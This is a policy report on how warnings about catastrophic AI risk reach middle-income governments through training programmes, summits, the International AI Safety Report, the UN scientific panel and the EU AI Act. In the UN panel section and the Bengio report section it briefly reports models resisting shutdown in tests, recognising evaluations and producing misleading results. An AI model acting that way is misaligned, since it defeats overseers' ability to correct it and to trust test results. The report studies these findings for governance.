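Several people have wanted a broader effort. A 2023 Project Syndicate essay, for example, called for scientists, technologists, philosophers and humanitarians "from every continent" to agree on a framework for governing AI, with the Pugwash movement as the model.

Pugwash itself has turned to AI, but mainly to its effect on nuclear weapons. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* describes a July 2026 meeting of Nobel laureates, nuclear experts and AI industry representatives, which Pugwash helped to organise on the papal estate at Castel Gandolfo. The participants discussed AI in nuclear command systems, autonomous weapons and the danger that machines could escalate a conflict faster than people can respond. They launched the Rome Declaration, which sets out six principles on AI and nuclear weapons. Karen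 Hallberg, a physicist from Argentina, a middle-income state, is secretary general of Pugwash, the organisation that IDAIS took as a precedent. She compared the moment to the start of the nuclear age. But her subject is military uses of AI, and a government could accept every principle in the declaration without asking a developer to test a frontier model.

Globethics, a foundation in Geneva, has brought more middle-income governments into discussions of AI safety. In 2025 it held a series of Track II dialogues on the subject, and diplomats from 12 missions, including those of South Africa, Bangladesh and Jordan, joined one dinner, according to Globethics' *Harnessing the Power of AI* (2026). The organisers wanted to discuss how to monitor and reduce catastrophic risks, but participants declined to rank any one such risk as the most serious, and one called doing so "almost impossible". Much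 of the discussion concerned students who stop thinking for themselves, the loss of dialects, and chatbots that harm vulnerable users. These are serious matters, but the discussion gave diplomats no clear causal account of catastrophic risk to report home.

In *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project at Geneva's Graduate Institute, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts about this kind of informal diplomacy. Their respondents considered academics and civil society groups the most trustworthy participants in AI governance, but thought they lacked the power to shape results. In Haas's terms, the academics have authority but hold no posts. Respondents trusted companies least, although companies have the technical knowledge.

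### Training for catastrophic risk in Nairobi and Cape Town

The ILINA Program is the clearest example of a group in a middle-income state whose work starts from catastrophic risk. It offers African undergraduates and recent graduates a seminar and a research fellowship. According to the ILINA Program (2024), the seminar lasted 12 weeks, in Nairobi or online, and fellows were paid $3,500 to work on AI, pandemics or animal welfare. The next year's seminar was more specialised, and its syllabus, *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus*, opens with the possibility that AI could endanger human safety on a catastrophic scale.

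ILINA's organisers have been open about wanting governments in the Global South to be more concerned about existential risks from AI. The ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* included how to achieve this among its research questions. The list of topics for the following round, the ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, begins with how African policymakers should govern AI, what their countries should borrow from European law, and which harms in the Global South would not occur without frontier AI. Biological and chemical misuse is still on the list, alongside surveillance, censorship and manipulation. The organisers seem to have learnt that African ministries need policies for their own countries more than they need further arguments for concern about AI.

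AI Safety South Africa, a similar organisation in Cape Town, has run two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* (2025). Its fellowship for research on how AI systems interact attracted over 1,000 applicants. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that ten people completed it in April 2026, with mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Toronto. The fellowship offered topics including "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose control of society bit by bit as they hand more decisions to AI. Some fellows came from outside Africa because the programme also aimed to make Cape Town an international centre for safety research.

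AI Safety South Africa has also met at least one senior official. In February 2026 it helped run a roundtable for African participants at the AI summit in New Delhi, with a panel that included Philip Thigo, the Kenyan president's special envoy on technology. He accepted that some scientists should study AI that escapes human control. But according to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), he then argued that the existential threats Africa actually faces are to democracy, social harmony and people's control over their own lives.

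### African and Indian researchers with a wider agenda

Many more African researchers work on a broader idea of safety. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) has 25 authors from universities, think tanks and research councils. Seven work at the Global Center on AI Governance and four at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana. At least five list an employer outside Africa. One of these is ILINA's coordinator, Cecil Abungu, a lawyer trained in Kenya and a doctoral student at Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*.

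They accept the standard division of AI risks into malicious use, malfunction and effects on society, and they acknowledge that some risks are remote but potentially catastrophic. Most of their examples are immediate: faked recordings in elections, mobile-money fraud, surveillance, job losses and models that work badly in African languages. Their discussion of loss of control covers hijacked drones, mercenaries and extremist propaganda. Only 26.8% of the African states they assessed showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and none had an AI safety institute. They propose one for the continent, along with an early-warning system that would test models in more than 25 African languages.

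An institute like that could also test for dangerous capabilities, since much of the equipment and training is the same. The University of Cape Town's AI initiative has taken a first step by running a research hub on safety, peace and security with the Global Center. The initiative's *About the Hub* describes plans for a university course in AI safety and work on disinformation. It also describes the hub's mission, which is to build African leadership so that Africans shape international debates instead of only responding to them.

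The Global South AI Safety Research Network began at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026 and now uses the name Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Its founders are Digital Futures Lab, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, and the International Innovation Corps. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records five projects for the first year:

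1. Tests of how models perform in many languages.
2. A classification of harms to women, so that people can report incidents consistently.
3. Guidelines for governments that buy AI.
4. Better methods of evaluation, starting with effects on jobs.
5. Tests of AI tools that give health information.

None of these concerns frontier misuse or loss of control. But the network appears to have much better access to government than ILINA or AI Safety South Africa does. Abhishek Singh, a leader of India's national AI programme, said at the launch that his team had discussed the idea with Aneja months earlier. He linked it to commitments AI companies had just made to the Indian government on sharing usage data and on multilingual testing. Thigo and a UN official also spoke, and Microsoft offered to help with infrastructure.

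Officials probably give access to groups that already work on official priorities. But the network's founders may instead have chosen modest projects to gain access, and could raise harder subjects later. Their next big publication, the Global South AI Safety Report, will be one sign of which is true. Digital Futures Lab announced it in *Issue #32* in May 2026, and it will cover how people build and use AI systems in these countries and the safety risks that result. A chapter on what happens when frontier models with weak safeguards spread to countries with poor cyber defences would bring catastrophic risk into a document that Indian officials may well read.

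### Argentina and Southeast Asia

Fewer warnings about catastrophic AI risk come from Latin America. Iván Arcuschin and Agustín Martinez Suñé organised AI safety research scholarships at the University of Buenos Aires, which pair students with established researchers. The American foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, funded them under a programme on risks from transformative AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Argentina*. The scheme trains computer scientists and has no obvious link to policy. The Rio institute does work on policy, but its project in the Global South network is on evaluation methods and jobs. Ebner and colleagues note that Latin America has no regional framework for AI governance, whereas the African Union has one, so Latin American experts must approach each government separately.

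In Southeast Asia, the activity centres on Singapore, a high-income state. Among contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, only Supheakmungkol Sarin of AI Safety Asia lists a Southeast Asian employer that is based outside Singapore or is region-wide. No contributor lists a ministry or university in Indonesia, Viet Nam, Thailand, Malaysia or the Philippines, although these countries are close to the venue and together have more than 500 million people.

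### Has anyone gained a government post?

In Singapore, members of the international network hold office. Kwok-Yan Lam, who runs the country's AI safety institute, signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing in March 2024, two months before the government made his research centre the institute. Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at the agency that regulates digital media, signed the IDAIS statement in Venice. The government has since hosted two large scientific exchanges on AI safety. Haas's model predicts this pattern, here in a state with no leading frontier lab, but the same pattern would appear if the government had already wanted Singapore to be a centre for AI safety and had picked suitable people to run it.

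No similar appointment is on record in a middle-income state outside China. In 2024, ILINA reported that alumni had received fellowships in AI governance and animal advocacy. AI Safety South Africa's examples of career changes are an engineer at a British training organisation, a research fellow and several people who have written papers. Both organisations are only a few years old, and a graduate who joined a ministry in 2024 would still be junior. But their training steers people towards research. The best jobs in the field are in London, Oxford or California, so a good programme in Nairobi can train staff for rich countries.

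Kenya shows that a government can create an office without appointing a safety specialist to it. President William Ruto appointed Thigo in March 2024, and Kenya became the only African founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes (Opoku, *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*). There is no sign that Thigo came from the safety community. He told the New Delhi roundtable that many governments think "AI is ChatGPT", and that kind of uncertainty ought to create demand for specialists. Kenyan policymakers have at least begun to hear from them. In September 2026, researchers presented the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that Bengio leads, at Daystar University (Kimaiyo, 2026, *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*). But an afternoon's briefing gives specialists much less influence than a permanent job in the ministry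 that drafts the rules.

### Does foreign money cost them credibility?

Foreign donors supply nearly all the money on record. Open Philanthropy recommended $294,000 for Abungu to organise a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism for students across English-speaking Africa. ILINA later asked donors for a $12,000 stipend per fellow in *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, posted on Manifund, with the money to go through a charity in California. AI Safety South Africa has received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy and won $134,000 from Britain's AI Security Institute. The British and Canadian governments fund the Cape Town hub through their development programmes, and IDRC, the Canadian funder, counts it as the twelfth AI laboratory in its African network. An IDRC employee is also among the African agenda's 25 authors.

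Most of the groups would not exist without these grants, and small sums pay for a lot. Fully funding one fellow in Cape Town costs about $20,500. Donors can also make a group independent of the companies it studies and of a government that might dislike its findings.

The drawback is that a sceptical official can dismiss the message as imported. Segun and colleagues themselves worry about foreign influence over African AI, though from American and Chinese technology companies. Research agendas also tend to match the donors' interests. ILINA studies catastrophic risk with money from a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risk, and the Cape Town hub studies social harms with money from development agencies. Donors may have changed what these groups work on, or chosen groups that already agreed with them. The public record doesn't show which happened. Nobody has yet asked African or Latin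 American officials whether a group's funding affects how far they trust it.

The African dispute over genetically modified crops suggests that foreign funding alone need not discredit advice. It probably helps if advisers also have standing at home that does not depend on a grant. In AI safety, the closest equivalent is support from public universities. The University of Cape Town provides research positions for the cooperative AI fellowship, and the University of Buenos Aires hosts the Argentine scholarships. A minister may find it harder to dismiss a professor on a public salary who also teaches future civil servants than a fellow on a twelve-week stipend.

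## What do summits, scientific reports and the UN carry?

The training programmes in Nairobi and Cape Town seldom reach ministers, but governments send ministers to summits. Since 2023, concern about catastrophic AI risk has also spread through official channels: a series of summits, a scientific report that the first summit commissioned, a network of government testing bodies, and two new UN institutions, a scientific panel and an annual dialogue.

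Middle-income states other than China hold about three in ten places in most of these bodies, based on the World Bank's income list for the year to June 2026. The table omits the annual dialogue because any UN member may attend.

| Body | Places | Middle-income states other than China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU | 8 |
| Advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report (2026) | 29 countries and three international bodies | 9 |
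| Founding members of the institutes' network (2024) | 9 countries and the EU | 1 |
| UN scientific panel (2026) | 40 individuals | 12 |

Participants have more influence over the text in some bodies than in others. A government that signs a declaration may have had little say in its wording, an adviser comments on a draft that someone else wrote, and a member of the UN panel helps write the report.

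As the meetings grew, governments talked less about catastrophe and more about development. The UN panel is an exception, probably because its members are scientists who serve in a personal capacity and don't have to defend a ministry's position.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain invited 30 countries to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight of them signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Türkiye and Ukraine all reached the first step of uptake that day by signing. At Seoul in May 2024, ministers agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to release a model if they could not keep its severe risks below a set limit.

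The next hosts had other interests, as shown by the names of their meetings, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) describes Paris as a celebration of large funding commitments, where the organisers presented regulation as a possible barrier to progress. It finds similar optimism at a separate African summit in Kigali that April. The Kigali declaration focused more on development than on systemic risk.

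Okolo and Raji (2026) report in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the Kigali text, which came with a proposal for a $60 billion AI fund. Only three African governments (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) had signed at Bletchley. If a norm's standing in Africa depends on how many governments have endorsed it, AI for development is far ahead of AI safety.

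Wiaterek and her co-authors wanted New Delhi to reconnect the two subjects. They argue that safety makes adoption last, and they support the argument with losses a finance minister would recognise. Costa Rica lost around 2.4% of a year's GDP to a 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 government agencies. The approach is sensible, but one of their figures must be wrong, and a finance ministry would notice. They put the cost of cybercrime to African nations in 2021 at 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion. Africa's GDP was roughly $2.7 trillion, so $4.12 billion would be about 0.15% of it.

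### Two safety sessions in New Delhi

The New Delhi programme still included catastrophic risk, but in smaller rooms. Two sessions on 20 February dealt with it directly. In the morning, Yoshua Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report with Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, and Adam Beaumont, who directs Britain's AI Security Institute. The only minister on that panel was Singapore's Josephine Teo, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

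Teo explained well why a country without frontier labs should care about AI safety. Singapore makes no aircraft, she said, but it runs a busy airport, so it has to care how others build and maintain planes. Her example of a safety measure was a law requiring online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once notified, which addresses a very different risk from loss of control. She also warned that badly aimed rules could make citizens believe their government had protected them when it hadn't.

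AI Safety Connect ran the evening session. Nicolas Miailhe says he founded the organisation partly to bring more countries into frontier AI safety. The panel included Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, the only minister from a middle-income state in either session. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises his remarks. He described the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which Southeast Asian governments set up while Malaysia chaired their regional association in 2025. He argued that standards without an agency to enforce them look strong on paper but have no effect. When the moderator asked for a priority for the next twelve months, he chose building lasting institutions.

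On money and skills, Sangbu Kim of the World Bank wanted developing countries to get help while they are still designing their systems, and to learn defence by running mock attacks with large technology companies. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, was the one who spoke about superintelligence. He said the worst danger lay in the race inside the leading labs and called for a slowdown.

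The speakers who knew developing countries best talked about capacity, while a rich-country campaigner talked about catastrophe. Deo did not reject the warning. He asked for what this report calls step five, enforcement with a budget, but did not give his own account of how a frontier model might cause a disaster. An official can want an enforcement agency for many reasons, most of them to do with local concerns.

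The summits also provide little lasting contact, because they have no permanent secretariat and each host rewrites the agenda. AI Safety Connect partly makes up for this by meeting every six months, at the summits and at the UN General Assembly, but ministers who attend one session are not obliged to attend the next.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley commissioned a scientific review of advanced AI, chaired by Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Each government that Britain had invited to the summit could nominate one adviser. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) lists the nominees and describes their role as advising the chair and sharing and promoting the findings in their own countries. This role makes them official intermediaries, so it matters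 where they worked.

Three of the nine representatives from middle-income states other than China held government posts. Kenya sent a deputy director in its ICT ministry, Nigeria a technical adviser to its communications minister, and Türkiye a director general from its industry ministry. India and Brazil chose professors. Mexico and the Philippines chose company founders, Indonesia the head of a body that promotes AI research and industry, and Ukraine the chair of its expert committee on AI. On Haas's account, the Kenyan and Turkish officials were the most promising because their posts were the most likely to be permanent.

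The advisers' influence on the text was modest. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) states on its contributors' page that the panel "provided technical feedback only". The nominating countries are still those invited to the 2023 Bletchley summit, except the United States. South Africa, Egypt, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Viet Nam and Argentina did not attend that summit and have not joined since. Authorship is slightly broader. Chinasa Okolo, for example, was one of the interim report's writers, though she runs her research organisation from Washington.

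The report makes more cautious claims about loss of control than its chair, Bengio, does. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) recorded broad agreement that the models of the time lacked the abilities to escape human control. Experts disagreed greatly about the likelihood of loss of control within the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some likely, and some unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition added that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes test results harder to trust. In New Delhi, Bengio named the growing autonomy of AI systems as the year's most important change. He said that people check what a chatbot proposes before they act on it, but an agent may work for days with passwords and internet access. He also called early evidence of how agents behave with each other "a bit concerning".

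A ministry official who reads the report therefore gets the norm's claims about cause and scale, along with the disagreement about them. The report omits the claim about remedy by design, because it endorses no policy. Nelson defended that choice in New Delhi as a way of providing common ground. Bengio thought something was missing between the science and the law, and suggested adding a set of policy options with their likely consequences. Those options might help a ministry with only a few people working on AI more than additional evidence would.

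There is little public evidence that ministries have used the report. The clearest case in a middle-income country is the briefing at Daystar University in Nairobi last September, where the presenters were researchers. The advisers may well have circulated the report among colleagues, but nobody has published an account of what followed.

### A network of testers

The plan to link AI safety institutes came out of a leaders' session in Seoul that included no middle-income state. When the network began work in San Francisco in November 2024, Kenya was the only middle-income state among its founding members. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British institute had also dropped the word earlier that year, when it became the AI Security Institute.

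The network mostly passes on testing methods. Beaumont told the New Delhi session that his institute tests models before and after release, and gives away its testing software, Inspect, so that outsiders can run evaluations too. He hoped independent evaluators would become as common as accounting auditors. A government that learns to use such tools can check a developer's claims for itself, an ability very few channels offer.

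Kenya joined a network of AI safety institutes without having one itself, but it brought a language the other members lacked. In 2025 the members jointly tested how well models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Kiswahili. This was mostly ordinary quality control. But models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, so someone whose request is refused in English may get an answer in another language. Testing in Kiswahili is one of the few tasks that serve a Kenyan ministry's own users and also bear on catastrophic misuse.

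Of the official channels, this one gives technical staff the most regular contact with each other but has the fewest members from middle-income states. Kenya's seat owes much to Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy. Kenya holds a presidential election in August 2027, and a new president could keep the seat but replace Thigo, who understands why it matters.

### Who drafts and who signs

Okolo and Raji ask who takes part when countries write rules for AI. They use "Global Majority" to mean countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania with a history of economic marginalisation, a group that overlaps with the middle-income states but is not identical to them. They credit Britain, South Korea and France with real progress through their summits, but find "a glaring absence of Global Majority leadership" there.

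Other bodies differ widely in membership. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, wrote its AI principles in 2019. Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico are members, and Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay adhere to the principles without being members. UNESCO, which has 194 members, issued its recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and Latin American governments have aligned their regional declaration with it. Okolo and Raji mainly complain that poorer countries tend to be invited to the sidelines or given a finished text to sign.

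The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is the first binding treaty on the subject. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate it, but none of its 16 signatories as of July 2025 was a Global Majority country. Taking part in the drafting may be necessary for a government to feel that a norm is its own, but it was not enough in this case.

Okolo and Raji record who was present but do not trace whose wording was kept. They focus mainly on fair access to AI and to decisions about it, so they do not ask whether wider participation would make governments worry more about catastrophe. Their evidence stops in July 2025, before the UN created its panel and India hosted the summit, both of which met part of their demand.

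### The UN's scientific panel

The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to review research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. Developing countries had wanted the panel, and the UN chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. When the Assembly met to appoint them on 12 February 2026, the United States, which has the most authority over frontier developers, called the panel an overreach and demanded a vote. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

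Twelve members come from middle-income states other than China, and three more come from poorer countries. The share of middle-income members is almost the same as on Bengio's advisory panel, but these twelve are authors rather than advisers. Their terms run until February 2029.

Their links to officials at home are less certain. At least five of the twelve work mainly for institutions in rich countries, according to the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal teaches at Princeton, Hoda Heidari of Iran at Carnegie Mellon, Rita Orji of Nigeria at Dalhousie in Canada and Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt at ETH Zürich. Bilal Mateen of Pakistan works for PATH, a health organisation based in Seattle. Vukosi Marivate in Pretoria, Teresa Ludermir in Pernambuco and Melahat Bilge Demirköz in Ankara work at universities in their own countries.

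India nominated Balaraman Ravindran, of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, to advise on Bengio's report. His centre co-founded the Global South network on AI safety in New Delhi, and he now helps write for the UN. He has no ministry post, so he doesn't quite fit Haas's picture of the insider. But if the warning reaches Indian officials through someone they already know, he is the most likely person to bring it.

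The panel published its first findings a week before governments met in Geneva. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the members warn that the gap between AI's abilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They give reasons:

- People with little expertise could use AI for cyberattacks or for harmful work in biotechnology.
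- Nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.
- In laboratory tests, models have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
- Leading models increasingly recognise a test and can produce misleading results.

This is a stronger statement on loss of control than most middle-income governments have received from a body they helped to create. Loss of control comes under the sixth of the report's eight headline findings, alongside languages, jobs, disinformation and children's rights. Like Bengio's other report, this one is allowed to inform policy but not prescribe it. The members suggest building national and regional safety institutes and lending technical staff to regulators, but they do not propose requiring developers to pass a test before release.

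The panel acknowledges that most countries, including many rich ones, cannot check any of this because they lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. An official in one of these countries has nobody at home to ask and must decide whether to trust the panel, so it matters that its authors include a Brazilian and a South African professor as well as Bengio.

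### Geneva, July 2026

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met on 6 and 7 July, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. The day before, Bengio told UN News that science could not guarantee that AI, by itself or in malicious hands, would not cause catastrophic harm. The Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, said developing countries most feared a divide so wide that they would never catch up, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

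The consultations had already shown the same split. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions, and IT-Online, a South African news site, reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups, including companies, academics and civil society, put safety first. The figures do not separate rich governments from poor ones, and "safety" is a broad term.

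Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the bloc through which developing countries negotiate at the UN. The Group of 77 (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The bloc welcomed the panel's report because it confirmed what developing countries had been saying about the concentration of computing power, data and skills, and it asked for training, money and technology. In one paragraph, it accepted that AI should be safe, secure and under human oversight. Its statement does not mention loss of control or catastrophic harm, although the panel had warned of both a week earlier. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), from a Geneva research body that developing countries run together, has the same phrase about development almost word for word, so the phrase was evidently in common use.

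A statement on behalf of more than 130 countries leaves out whatever any of them disputes, so some governments may be more worried than the bloc's text suggests. It also shows what they could all agree to ask for. The statement gave human rights no more attention than catastrophe. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, found no reference to rights in it, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay, speaking for itself, stressed them. Across all the statements, the paper found very little about a forum that could keep AI from threatening peace or security. The theme most delegations shared was access to the technology.

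The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four points on which the co-chairs saw agreement in their summary, none of them about catastrophic risk. These are that AI holds promise for development if governments weigh its risks; that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits; that human rights, especially children's, need protection; and that no government can manage AI alone.

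Some people in Geneva wanted the whole norm. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science and technology minister, co-led the discussions on safe AI with Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies. In September the two wrote that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, and should publish their safety protocols (Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*). The World Bank classed Costa Rica as a middle-income country until 2025. The 2022 ransomware attack on the country may explain some of the minister's interest better than any report does.

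Bogantes Zamora and Finlay complain that the scientists who study AI's risks and the diplomats who negotiate over them work separately. The panel presented its findings in Geneva, but no procedure requires the Dialogue to respond to them. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want a formal link between the two before the Dialogue's next session, in New York in May 2027, and a trust fund to pay for delegates from poorer countries, like the one that supports the climate panel. The Group of 77 (2026) made a similar request for travel funding in April.

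Neither proposal alone would keep the same officials involved. The Dialogue lasts two days a year, and UN ambassadors leave their posts every few years. In October the president of the General Assembly appointed new co-chairs for 2027, from South Korea and from Saint Kitts and Nevis. Both are high-income countries, and neither diplomat chaired the talks in Geneva.

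## What comes with foreign laws, money and technology?

A middle-income government can ignore a UN report without consequences, but it has more trouble ignoring a law that its exporters must obey, an offer of free training or a plan for a data centre. Officials want or fear these things for reasons that have little to do with AI safety. Whether they come with a warning about catastrophe depends on where they come from.

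| What arrives | How it treats catastrophic risk | Main reason to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules on high-risk uses of AI | Omits it | Imitation |
| EU rules on the most powerful models | Carries it | Pressure, on companies more than on states |
| Council of Europe convention | Omits it | Persuasion, about human rights |
| Chinese policy documents and training | Carries it in the documents, with little outside checking | Inducement |
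| American technology exports and trade terms | Mostly discourages it | Inducement and pressure |
| AI companies | Carry it in their safety policies, omit it from most deals, and resist some rules | Inducement |

### The part of the EU AI Act that other states copy

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains two sets of rules. The first bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. The second covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Under Article 51, such a model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including with simulated attacks, to reduce the risks, and to report serious incidents to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission.

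Only the model rules carry the norm on catastrophic risk. Under the use rules, a chatbot becomes high-risk when a company uses it to rank job applicants, and the company must guard against bias. If the same chatbot can explain how to grow a dangerous virus, that matters only under the model rules. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply with the model rules, and its list of risks includes loss of control and help with biological or nuclear weapons. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code's safety chapter may indicate what the rest of the world will come to expect of frontier developers.

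So far other governments have mostly copied the EU AI Act's rules on how AI is used. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 jurisdictions with no frontier developer, including Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa. It found that, outside South Korea, governments that borrowed from the Act adopted its high-risk category, but none adopted its general-purpose model category by name. South Korea set its own threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European figure. A model must also meet two other conditions to be covered, and the Korean law names no catastrophic risk.

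The difference is clearest on loss of control. Schwab and colleagues counted eleven provisions about assessing that risk, and all five that applied before a model's release were European. They acknowledge that they took their categories partly from the EU AI Act, which makes the EU look more complete. But they also counted voluntary guidance and unpassed bills, so a government could appear in the total without having adopted binding rules.

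Viet Nam, which is not among the 20, has copied foreign law more openly than most. Its AI law took effect on 1 March 2026, according to the official translation in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Rajah & Tann writes in *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* that much of it comes straight from the EU Act. Another firm's summary, Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam artificial intelligence law foundation and outlook* (2026), notes similar terms but also many discrepancies and vague points.

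Vietnam imitated foreign AI law, with some bargaining over the cost to investors. Its drafters made some of their changes to the provisions that would have carried the norm on catastrophic risk. A late draft cut the duties on general-purpose models and dropped some requirements for foreign suppliers (MLex, *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms*). The final version had three levels of risk instead of four (MLex, *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties*, 2025).

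Peru has two AI laws that follow the European pattern, but *Burying the Brussels Effect*, a paper from the Washington think tank CEPA, reports doubts about whether anyone in Peru can enforce them. The paper found few other countries copying the European approach.

Governments have practical reasons to copy the use rules and leave out the model rules. A ministry can inspect a local bank or employer, and it probably has a regulator that already does. The model rules would apply to a handful of foreign companies, and the EU assigned their enforcement to a specialised office that few countries could staff. Schwab and colleagues found that about four in five of the 144 bodies handling AI in their sample existed before they were given that task. They hypothesise that governments regulate the people their existing institutions already reach.

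### Does European law change the models everyone uses?

A middle-income country might benefit from the EU's AI rules without copying them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set standards far beyond its borders. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, distinguishes two forms of it. Governments may use an EU law as a template, as Brazil did with European data-protection law, or companies may decide to follow the European standard everywhere, which requires no decision by any other government.

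*Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* sets out the conditions for EU rules to shape regulation elsewhere. The EU needs a large market, a capable regulator and strict rules, and customers and suppliers must not be able to escape those rules easily. It must also be hard for a company to make one version of its product for Europe and another for everyone else.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) argued early on that the EU's AI Act would spread, especially through large American companies that sell high-risk systems. Both worked at institutes close to the AI safety field. They wrote before ChatGPT's release, and the debate has since moved to whether companies can offer different versions of a general-purpose model in different markets.

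Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard, argues that AI companies can meet European rules without applying the same standard in other countries, according to Schwab and colleagues. European data-protection law made companies rebuild the systems that stored and processed personal data, and once they had paid for that, they had little reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. An AI company, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork. Suppose it spends $500 million on a model and $5 million on the risk assessments and documents that Europe requires. It can give European customers the full file and Nigerian customers a short summary at almost no extra cost, because it has already paid for the model.

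M. V. Iradukunda, writing for the ILINA Program in Nairobi, argues that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, so a company would have to pay to make a different model for each market. If it doesn't, its European safety measures become the worldwide minimum.

The reply is strong for anything that happens during training. If a developer removes dangerous biology from the training data or trains a model to refuse certain requests, users in Lagos and Lyon get the same result. The reply is weaker for filters that check each question and answer, because a company can switch these on in some countries only. It fails for incident reports, which go to Brussels. Christoph accepts part of the reply, making an exception for frontier models, where the rules may eventually require changes to the model if the EU specifies those changes early enough.

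In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) argues that European rules will spread if one set of documents costs a company less than several. Each test report would state which version of a model the testers examined, how much access they had, what methods they used and which dangers they looked for. A regulator elsewhere could then decide whether the tests were good enough without repeating them. He thinks this would work best for countries that import AI, since those with industrial ambitions may prefer their own tests. He expects the reports to be read by regulators in Ottawa, Singapore, Tokyo and Canberra, which all have more specialists to read them than Nairobi or Jakarta.

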